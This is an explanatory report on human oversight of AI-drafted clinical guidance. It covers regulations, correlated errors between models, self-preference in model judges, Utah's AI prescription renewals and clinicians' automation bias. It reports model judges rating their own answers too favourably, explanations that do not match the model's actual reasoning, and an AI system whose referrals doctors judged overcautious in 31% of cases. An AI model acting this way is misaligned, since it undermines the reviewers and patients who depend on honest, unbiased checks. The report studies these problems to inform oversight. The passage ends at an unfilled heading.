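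Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, according to the supporting information for NHS England's consultation, although the consultation itself calls them mandatory. This duty means they have to take a standard seriously, but may depart from it for a good reason. A change in the law in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers, but the 2018 versions do not.

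Enforcement is also weak, according to people who work with the standards. NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Participants consistently said compliance checks were insufficient and wanted clearer consequences for non-compliance. All the groups supported keeping the requirements mandatory and named AI governance as an important gap. People who attend a focus group on safety standards probably care about safety more than most, so the findings may overstate support for mandatory requirements, but participants have little reason to exaggerate the weakness of rules they apply themselves. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on a revision.

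### Rules on using AI in guidelines

In 2025, the Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline organisations, published principles for using AI. Under its accountability principle, people should direct and oversee the use of AI so that they are accountable for how they use the output and can keep that use within the law. Under another principle, additionality, AI should bring some gain over working without it, which could be speed, a useful second view, or a task that people would not otherwise have the resources to do.

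*GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues, 2026) turns these principles into practical steps. It adds 49 items about AI to the original checklist, which divides guideline development into 18 topics. Several would help the people who approve a guideline. Under these items, developers should separate the roles of AI and people in forming recommendations, agree in advance how to resolve disputes about AI output, and describe how people validated any data that AI extracted, including any measured error rates. Experts in AI, data science and healthcare should also review the AI output thoroughly. No item specifies who should approve the finished guideline.

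Six of the items concern conflicts of interest. A panel member with shares in an AI company, for example, should disclose them, and someone with a significant conflict should not help choose the tool. This is a sensible addition to the usual rules, because a person who profits from a tool is badly placed to judge whether its draft is good enough. The issue is practical in this field, since the paper discloses that two of the extension's own authors work for and hold shares in Evidence Prime, which makes software for guideline developers.

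The team used AI to write the first draft of the extension, which provides a small test of AI drafting. In February 2024 they prompted ChatGPT 4.0 for items on each of the 18 topics, and it proposed 149. They removed 117 (78.5%), five because they repeated the original checklist and 112 because they were not about using AI tools to develop guidelines. Some of these were about guidelines for using AI in healthcare instead. The team modified 19 of the remaining 32 and kept 13 largely unchanged. People added 17 items to cover important omissions.

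Marques‐Cruz and colleagues take this as support for human appraisal of AI output. It is, but the model is old, they used only one prompt, and removing an irrelevant item from a list is about the easiest correction a reviewer can make. The 17 additions are better evidence, because the reviewers had to notice what the list lacked. People make mistakes in such documents too. The paper misstates the share of removed items as 79.2%, and its published table has 51 items instead of 49.

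The team tried the extension on recent allergic rhinitis guidelines whose developers had used AI to generate questions and help with the search. The guidelines met 14 of the 25 applicable items. They did not address conflicts of interest related to AI, for instance. A member of the guidelines' steering group did the scoring after the guidelines were largely finished, so the test shows that the items can reveal gaps but not that using them improves a guideline.

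The evidence reviews that guidelines rely on have their own rules for AI. In late 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish these reviews issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under the statement, review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain ultimately responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI, and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, which would include risk-of-bias ratings. Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* explains that the statement supports a wider set of recommendations called RAISE, which also cover the developers of AI tools.

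The statement puts the burden of proof on the authors, which is stricter than a general call for care. But its key messages require "human oversight" without specifying how much a person has to read. An author could claim to be overseeing the work after rereading everything or after looking only at the studies on which two models disagree.

About 70 guideline developers, researchers and others discussed AI at a workshop in Australia in 2026. According to *AI in Guidelines*, published by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, participants thought some of the risks were manageable if developers always treated AI output as a draft and put it through full review, verification and sign-off. They favoured AI for structured, repetitive tasks such as removing duplicates and taking minutes. They also wanted standards on which tools are acceptable and how to disclose their use, which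 suggests that many had been working without any.

Few of these documents bind anyone:

| Document | Who should follow it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| GIN principles | Guideline developers | Advice |
| Checklist extension by Marques‐Cruz and colleagues | Guideline developers | Advice, unless an organisation adopts it as a rule |
| *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* | Authors who publish reviews with the four organisations | A condition of publishing with them, but not law |
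| NHMRC workshop summary | Australian guideline developers | Participants' views |

The joint statement is the only one of the four with an obvious penalty, since an editor can decline a review whose authors can't justify their use of AI. It would apply to a Cochrane review of aspirin but not to a panel that used the review to write a recommendation, even if AI drafted the whole recommendation.

The large guideline bodies have so far published mostly general commitments about their own use of AI. Those from NICE and WHO do not specify when an approver should refuse approval. NICE, which has an internal procedure for testing AI tools, promises "responsible and effective use" of AI in guideline development. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper on health policy in general, describes AI as complementing human judgement rather than replacing it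 and recommends human oversight.

### US law on decision support

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the basis of whether a clinician can check its advice. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions:

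- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

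Decision support software that meets all four criteria is "non-device" software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates the rest as medical devices.

The condition about independent review is the closest American law comes to defining a proper human check on this kind of software. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and the sources of its advice, such as a guideline with its date or version. They should also explain in plain language how the software reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should show any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, as the extra line in the pancreatic rule does.

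The FDA does not think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also expects automation bias to be worse in urgent situations. This is realistic, since information gives no protection if nobody has time to read it. The same reasoning would apply to a committee chair who has to sign forty rules in one morning, but the FDA's guidance covers software for clinicians, not hospital committee meetings.

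Many ordinary rules qualify for the exemption if they meet all the conditions. The FDA's examples include order sets, drug-interaction warnings and reminders about preventive care that follow practice guidelines, so a reminder about aspirin in pregnancy would probably qualify. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options instead of a single directive. Under its current guidance, however, it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. That guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Developers must meet the Act's conditions, but the guidance is not binding and they may meet those conditions in other ways.

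### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. *EU AI Act human oversight* describes a related duty in Article 26(2), which requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

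These duties come close to what a hospital committee needs for approval, including authority, understanding and the power to refuse. But they apply to people who supervise a running system, and they don't require anyone to read every output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for medical advice.

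None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and *Article 113 entry into force and application* give the same new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. Decision-support software that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date, if it is high-risk at all.

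### Tools that only draft guidelines

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 seems to cover an AI system used only to draft guidelines, although this is an inference from the definitions. The FDA's guidance concerns software that supports decisions about patients. A guideline team spends weeks or months turning a drafting tool's output into advice for a whole population. If the FDA did treat such a tool as decision support, the tool might still be exempt, because it works on published text and the team has time to check its sources.

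In the EU, the most likely way for a clinical tool to become high-risk is to count as a medical device. Under the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) from the MDCG, a group of member-state representatives, software must have a medical purpose of its own to count as one. Word processing does not qualify, but software that creates or modifies medical information may if its purpose is medical. One question in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?*, a flowchart based on the same guidance, is whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients. A tool that drafts a recommendation for all pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia does not seem to do this. It also seems unlike the Annex III uses that Cobalt mentions.

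The MDCG guidance states that the risk of harm to patients is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. An app used in one clinic could therefore be a device when a tool for drafting national guidelines would not be, even though a wrong dose introduced by the drafting tool could injure far more people than a fault in the app.

Some doubt remains because the MDCG guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Other parts of the AI Act may apply to a drafting tool even if Article 14 doesn't. The amended Act still requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI, and the transparency duties in Article 50 may affect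 some AI-written text. Neither requires anyone to check a guideline before publishing it.

Under EU law, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer describes. A company that sells a drafting tool to guideline panels might therefore have to treat it as a medical device if the company began marketing it to doctors for choosing a patient's treatment. If a hospital uses the tool to write a decision-support rule, the rule may count as device software even though the tool does not.

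The law therefore relies heavily on the people who approve guidelines. The FDA groups clinical guidelines with information that someone has independently verified as accurate, reliable and complete in all material respects, and it lets developers cite them as the basis for their software's advice. If an AI system drafts "75 mcg" of aspirin instead of "75 mg" and a panel approves the guideline without noticing, a reminder in a prescribing system could then recommend 75 mcg and link to the guideline. A careful doctor who follows the link will find that the two doses match, and unless she knows the usual dose, her independent review will wrongly confirm the one recommended.

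## The case against letting AI approve its own output

The usual case against letting an AI system approve what it has drafted combines four claims:

1. A second check protects readers only so far as its errors differ from the drafter's.
2. A model that checks its own text, or a close relative's, repeats many of the drafter's errors and may favour its own wording.
3. Approval needs someone who has to answer for the result.
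4. Recommendations weigh one value against another, and a panel has standing to do this that a model lacks.

Experiments can test the claims about errors and favouritism, and better models could weaken them. The claims about accountability and values don't depend on the model's accuracy, so someone could accept them and still think the worry about shared errors is exaggerated.

### How much a second check adds

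Suppose a model drafts 1,000 statements and gets 100 of them wrong, and a checker with the same 10% error rate reviews them. The checker will miss about ten of the 100 mistakes if its errors are independent of the model's, but it will miss all of them if it goes wrong on the same statements.

Most real cases fall in between. Let p be the miss rate of each checker and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The probability that both miss the same error is:

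p² + r·p(1−p)

The p² term is the probability that both miss a statement if their errors are unrelated. The other term, r × p(1−p), is the extra overlap when their errors are correlated, where r is the correlation and p(1−p) is the variance of an error that either happens or doesn't. With p at 10%, both miss 1% of statements when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5.

| Second check on a draft with 100 errors in 1,000 statements | Errors left |
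|---|---|
| Equally good model, r = 0 | 10 |
| Equally good model, r = 0.5 | 55 |
| Equally good model, r = 1 | 100 |
| Independent person who misses 30% | 30 |

If the checker's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the drafter's, a checker that judges 90% of all statements correctly catches only 45 of the drafter's 100 errors. A producer who knew only the checker's overall accuracy would expect it to catch 90.

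The independent human reviewer misses three times as many errors on average as the second model, but leaves only 3% of the statements wrong. The second model would leave fewer wrong only if the correlation between its errors and the drafter's were below about 0.22.

That 3% comes from multiplying 10% by 30%, which assumes that the person judges each statement for herself instead of deferring to the draft. If, for example, she accepts half the statements without checking them and misses 30% of the errors in the other half, she leaves 65 errors, more than the second model leaves at a correlation of 0.5.

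### Asking a model to check itself

The simplest self-check is to ask a model to review what it has just written. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, using 36 studies behind the Japanese sepsis guideline. They had three models extract data from each study, then told each model to find problems in its answer and improve it.

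For background facts, such as a study's design, the share of correct entries rose by between one and three and a half percentage points. For outcomes, such as deaths, Gemini 1.5 Pro's share rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. Nearly all its original errors were omissions, some of which a second look can fix. In the first session, the other two models made more errors on outcomes with the extra instruction than without it. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 77 to 91, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 31 to 47. Some of the increase may be chance, because both models' answers varied a good deal from session to session.

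These models date from 2024, and newer ones may review their own work better. Still, the experiment gives little reason to treat a model's review of its own output as an approval.

Asking the same question many times has a similar weakness. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, put medical exam questions to Qwen3-8B, a small model, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions but were wrong on 100 of them. No check based on agreement could have flagged those 100 answers. The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model to reconsider. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. Challenging a model therefore gives more information than asking it again, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

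Related models also share errors, although their relatedness is only part of the reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Being from the same company raised that figure by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models tended to share errors even when different companies had built them.

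The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a value of r. But it matters for systems such as GUIDE, which often call in a person only when two outputs differ.

A buyer may also find it hard to tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

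### Favouring its own wording

A model could recognise good work and still mark its own too generously. To measure this, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality, since a model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models from four families each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it.

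All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two Qwen models, which came last overall, favoured their own answers, so the effect did not depend on writing well. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, as the average was then 1.26 places.

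Hiding the author's name does not remove the bias, because the judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names. When the researchers revealed the names, the effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The judges were probably responding to features of style or reasoning that they share with their own answers. A judge also favoured its family's two answers, by 1.27 places, but one of those was its own, so this average doesn't show how much it favoured the other model's.

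An approver passes or refuses drafts, though, which is closer to scoring them than ranking them, and the scores were less consistent than the rankings. Four judges scored their own answers clearly higher than the other judges did, two gave them almost the same score, and two gave them a lower one. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may be a strict marker. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment can't show which judge's rankings were most accurate.

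Dinc and Ardic (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score answers to 40 cases about blood-vessel devices. GPT-4o gave its own answers 409 points out of 480, while Claude gave them 455. Claude gave its own answers 441, and GPT-4o gave them 446. Each model scored its own answers lower than the other model did, and lower than it scored the other model's answers. Two judges are too few to overturn the result from eight, but they show that self-preference isn't universal.

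General leniency may be a larger problem than AI evaluators' bias towards their own model families. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, AI evaluators scored answers from their own families higher than physicians did, but they also inflated the scores of other models. *CLExEval* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical reasoning. The judge that was best at rejecting bad answers, GPT-4o-mini, still passed nearly half of those that reviewers agreed had failed, though it is a small and dated model.

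### Using an unrelated model

An obvious alternative to self-approval is to have a different company's model check the output. This can work very well against invented facts, because two models rarely invent the same one. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, describes an experiment that paired GPT-4-turbo with Claude 3 Opus for data extraction. When the two agreed, they were right 94% of the time, and the rate of invented data fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

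The best result for unrelated models comes from outside medicine. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematical ones. The paper sets aside two of the six as not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

A rate of 2% or 3% would satisfy many producers. But shared conventions are a particular worry in clinical guidance, where producers often update a recommendation because the conventional advice has turned out to be wrong. Models from every company have probably been trained on years of text that repeats the old advice.

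Work on real trial reports is less encouraging. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro. Each model separately extracted 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and teenagers, for a total of 384 items. The work took about half an hour and cost $3.22.

Both models were fully correct on 315 items (82%). The paper reports that at least one was fully correct on 365 (95.1%), but its own table adds up to 339 (88.3%). By the table's count, neither model was fully correct on 45 items. Both were wrong on 15 of these, both were partly right on 28, and one was wrong and the other partly right on 2. The models often left out a range or another measure of spread. They also mixed up details of the original and repeat surgeries.

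GPT-5.2 was wrong outright on 25 items and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 of the same items, whereas unrelated errors would have overlapped on only one or two. The correlation between their errors is about 0.63. In the example of 1,000 statements, a second model with this correlation would miss 67 of the 100 errors.

The true correlation between the models' errors may be lower. Two medical students and a surgical resident wrote the reference answers, and any mistake in those would count against both models. The models also worked from the same prompt, so an unclear instruction could mislead both. But a producer whose own prompts and reference answers have the same faults would face the same problem.

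Comparing the two models' outputs would not have exposed most of the partial answers. The models gave the same response on 342 items, but both were fully correct on only 315. GUIDE also had trouble catching numbers that both its agents left out.

When AI models agree, they are more likely to be right about some items than others. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), four models from different companies extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. The four gave identical answers 910 times, and 129 of those answers (14.2%) did not match the experts'. After the researchers allowed for differences in wording, 43 (4.7%) were still wrong. Under strict matching, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on the simplest items, but only 8 times out of 21 on the items that needed the most interpretation.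 A producer might therefore accept unanimous answers for a study's basic details but still have a person read its methods.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. Forecasting is an extreme case because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, though that applies to people too.

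If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, better models won't necessarily have less correlated errors. But they will make fewer errors, which could matter more. If two models each miss 2% and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 1.6%. The second model adds very little, but 1.6% is still far below the 5.5% in the original example. High correlation is a good reason not to count a second model as a full second check, but a weaker reason to distrust an accurate drafter.

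### Who answers for the advice

A model can't lose a licence, pay damages or appear before a regulator, which some people regard as a decisive argument against letting it approve its own output. However, the company that sells the model or the hospital that installs it can do at least some of these things. Accountability alone therefore doesn't require a person to read every item, as long as a person or organisation answers for the result.

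Removing the clinician changes who is liable for a mistake. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that an American doctor advised by AI is still supposed to exercise independent judgement before the advice reaches a patient, and that her position may shield the developer from some claims. If the AI prescribes directly, no doctor fills that role, and someone has to settle in advance who pays for a mistake. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* calls for pharmacist oversight and clearly defined accountability.

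Answering for a decision also means explaining it. A model can answer an approver's questions, but its stated reasons may not be what produced its advice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same clinical answer 81% of the time but on average shared less than a tenth of the concepts they cited in support. The paper also found that the more consistently a model repeated an answer, the worse it scored on whether its stated reasons were the real ones. Agreement between models is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two experts, who can be more convincing when they reach the same conclusion by different routes. A committee that asks such a model to justify a dose may get a good argument that had little to do with the choice.

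People also rationalise, but a committee can ask a human developer what she read and when, check her answer against the minutes, and hold her to it later.

### Who decides what a benefit is worth

WHO's panel made a value judgement when it left low-risk women out of its aspirin recommendation. GPT-5.1's recommendation to wait in hernia cases where the European Hernia Society had stayed neutral also involved a value judgement.

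Being able to predict what patients would choose does not give a model the authority to choose for them. A model might judge patients' values better than a panel does, because it could draw on thousands of interviews and surveys, whereas the committee that advised on cataract lenses without GUIDE had one lay member. This is a good argument for giving the panel a summary of those interviews and surveys.

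WHO appointed the 16 people who advised it on aspirin, and nobody elected them. Their authority came from that appointment and from a procedure that made them declare their interests and give reasons that others could dispute. An organisation with that authority could also use it in advance, by setting a rule for a model to apply. For example, it could decide to recommend a cheap and safe drug whenever doctors need to treat fewer than 50 people to prevent one serious case. The model would then decide individual recommendations using a threshold that people had chosen.

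The claim about values therefore holds in a narrower form. Someone with standing has to choose the trade-off, rather than leaving the model to set it unnoticed while drafting, but they need not choose it again for every recommendation.

### The weaknesses of human approval

Defenders of wider delegation can point out that human review is also fallible, and AI may already be the better checker for some tasks. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, cite a test of fact-checking in which AI agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports errors in 5.2% of the data the model extracted. People also make extraction errors. Sanlier and colleagues cite a study of 201 systematic reviews of side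 effects, 85.1% of which contained at least one.

The apparent error in WHO's bleeding figures is a strong argument for using AI in verification, because a program that recalculated every risk ratio would have caught it. A producer that refuses such a check because a machine performs it is probably leaving mistakes in its guidance.

However, the results depend heavily on the model and the task. When Pakull and colleagues asked six openly available models to find clinical errors in German letters to patients, the best combination of model and prompt found 90% of them and the worst found 13%. All six also tended to favour AI-written discharge summaries over human-written ones. Using a judge model from another company may therefore avoid a bias towards its own text but still leave a bias towards text that reads like a model's.

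In Dinc and Ardic's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost track of the cases and answered the wrong one 15 times. Claude, acting as a judge, still gave it 89% of the available points, apparently because it rewarded good reasoning about the wrong patient. GPT-4o, using the same written criteria, gave it 57%. A hospital's opinion of Gemini would therefore have depended heavily on which judge it chose.

Human approval is often a formality. A committee chair who signs forty rules unread removes none of their errors. A second model with a correlation of 0.5 would remove 45 of every 100 errors, so patients would be safer with the model's check than with her signature. The argument against self-approval does not justify such a signature. Her signature still has some value if she can withdraw a rule when complaints arrive, but that is a reason to keep her authority and add the model's check.

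The hardest objection is that people can't read everything that AI now writes. Dinc and Ardic estimate that one model's answers to just 40 detailed cases can fill 400 to 500 pages. Delay also does harm. If careful approval takes two years, patients get the old advice in the meantime, and a quicker but somewhat worse check might injure fewer of them.

This argument is serious for routine edits and for answers that software composes on demand, but much weaker for new recommendations. Each guideline contains a limited number of decisions about what to advise, so a producer can reserve its scarce human time for those and use AI for the larger volume of supporting work. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers automatically, and checking quickly where three of the four models agree, would cut the work of reviewing extracted data by about 59%. Wrong answers on which all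 four models agree would then be accepted.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in delegating clinical decisions to AI. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, whose AI system checks their prescription history, asks clinical questions and can send the renewal to a pharmacy. State and federal rules would normally prevent this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

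Utah's scheme for AI prescription renewals covers about 190 common medicines. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it excludes pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. For each group of medicines, the company's doctors review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the system works alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

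TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

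These results are a reasonable start, but they come from the stage when doctors were reviewing every recommendation. They show how often doctors agreed with the AI and can't show what happens to patients when no doctor reviews the recommendation. The 9% figure is more useful because a system working alone would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy.

The threshold of 250 is also low for finding rare dangers. If one renewal in 250 were dangerous, doctors who reviewed 250 would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Doctors would be much more likely to find the problem in the next 1,000 reviews, but by then the patient may have taken the drug.

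According to later figures that journalists obtained from the state, cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. With so few cases, the absence of adverse events is weak evidence of safety, even if the company's count is complete.

Accountability is unsettled. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has argued that the contract is unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's medical licensing board says it learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the scheme.

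State officials agreed to the scheme, and a licensed prescriber had already chosen each patient's drug, so the AI wasn't quite approving its own output. It decided which requests belonged to a class of decisions that people had approved in advance. A reference publisher could handle low-risk edits in a similar way. A new recommendation is much harder to treat this way, because no clinician has already made the underlying decision and a mistake affects every patient whose doctor follows it.

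In a more experimental example, researchers in China tested an autonomous AI agent that prescribed a drug to prevent a dangerous immune reaction after transplants of blood-forming cells. In *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, they describe the trial as evidence that doctors and patients can be receptive to such a system. However, patients can be receptive to a system that makes mistakes.

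Leaving out uncertain cases can also make an autonomous system look better than it is. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, discuss a primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. That figure covers only cases in which the system was confident enough, and agreement on the excluded cases was 87.0%. Some of these critics work for a company in the same field, but their point is fair. The filter removed most of the bad diagnoses, which supports letting a system refer doubtful cases to people. But the 96.3% applies only if someone is available to handle the excluded cases.

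### A reviewer more accurate than any panel

Suppose an AI reviewer judges 1,000 draft statements, including some written by the same model, and is wrong about ten, while the best human panel is wrong about 100. No one has shown that such a reviewer exists, but imagining one makes it clear which claims depend on today's error rates.

The objection about shared errors would largely disappear, because any tendency to repeat the drafter's mistakes would already have shown up in the tests as part of the ten. The same goes for self-preference. If a bias towards its own wording had led the reviewer to pass bad advice, it would have been wrong more often.

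Human review could make the guidance worse. Suppose the human panel would make 100 errors in judging the statements and the AI reviewer would make ten. If the panel rejudged every statement and always had the last word, the published text would contain the panel's 100 errors instead of the AI reviewer's ten. The panel would do better to intervene only where it had a specific reason to think the AI reviewer was wrong.

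Proving the AI reviewer's accuracy would be difficult, because the panel could not supply the correct answers for testing a reviewer better than itself. Testers would have to plant known errors in drafts or wait for later trials to show who had been right. The results would apply only to the version and kinds of content tested. After an update, the producer would need to retest the reviewer, because the earlier results would be for a different system.

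Some accountability would remain, because someone would still have to choose the AI reviewer, examine its test results, answer for any harm and be able to switch it off. That person wouldn't need to read every statement, just as NICE's directors don't reread the trials.

More accurate AI would weaken the claim about values least, because no test can show that a reviewer is right about what a benefit is worth. A perfectly accurate AI reviewer could confirm that doctors would have to treat 151 low-risk women with aspirin to prevent one case of pre-eclampsia. It could also report how often the drug causes bleeding and what women in surveys say they would accept, but WHO would still have to decide whether to recommend the treatment.

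## Automation bias in clinicians who receive AI advice

A human reviewer who misses 30% of a draft's errors still removes most of them if she judges each statement for herself. Experiments suggest that many clinicians do not judge for themselves when a computer gives them advice. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis or prescribing, and none involves approving guidance, but they are the best evidence on how well clinicians catch a computer's mistakes.

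### Two kinds of error

Mosier and colleagues define automation bias as the use of automated output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on AI in hiring. A clinician with this bias relies on the computer's answer instead of examining the evidence.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A clinician makes a commission error by following output that is wrong, for example by withholding a safe drug because a prescribing system warned against it. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example by prescribing a drug that could kill the patient when no warning appears. Someone reviewing guidance makes a commission error if she accepts a draft that gives the aspirin dose as "75 mcg" instead of 75 mg, and an omission error if she doesn't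 notice that the draft leaves out the advice on bleeding.

Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice. They link missing advice to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. A low rate of "automation bias" in a paper that follows this usage may not include omissions.

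### Anchoring, confirmation bias, fatigue and sensible reliance

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers call this a form of automation bias, but it might be anchoring, the tendency to favour the first answer one sees, whoever supplies it. A colleague's suggestion might have had the same effect. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same suggestion and telling only one of them that it came from software. Any extra deference in that group would be due to the automation.

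Confirmation bias favours what the clinician already believes, as when a doctor who suspects pneumonia barely reads AI output that agrees. A doctor who suspects a blood clot but drops the idea because the AI suggests pneumonia may instead be showing automation bias. The two biases can reinforce each other. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may look less closely at AI output that supports what they already suspect.

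Tired doctors make mistakes with or without AI advice, so an experiment on automation bias would have to compare equally tired doctors who do and don't receive it. Fatigue can also make people worse at supervising a machine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift.

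Automation bias is hardest to tell apart from justified reliance. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and she cannot tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. If she always follows the tool, she will make five errors in 100 cases instead of 20. She is therefore right to follow it every time, even though this means following it when it is wrong.

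Automation bias is defined by how a clinician reaches a decision, but most experiments record only the decision itself. There is therefore a stronger case for attributing an error to automation bias when the clinician could easily have found the evidence against the advice. The rate at which doctors accept advice is a poor measure of the bias, because it could be high either because they are careless or because the tool is good. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

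### How researchers measure automation bias

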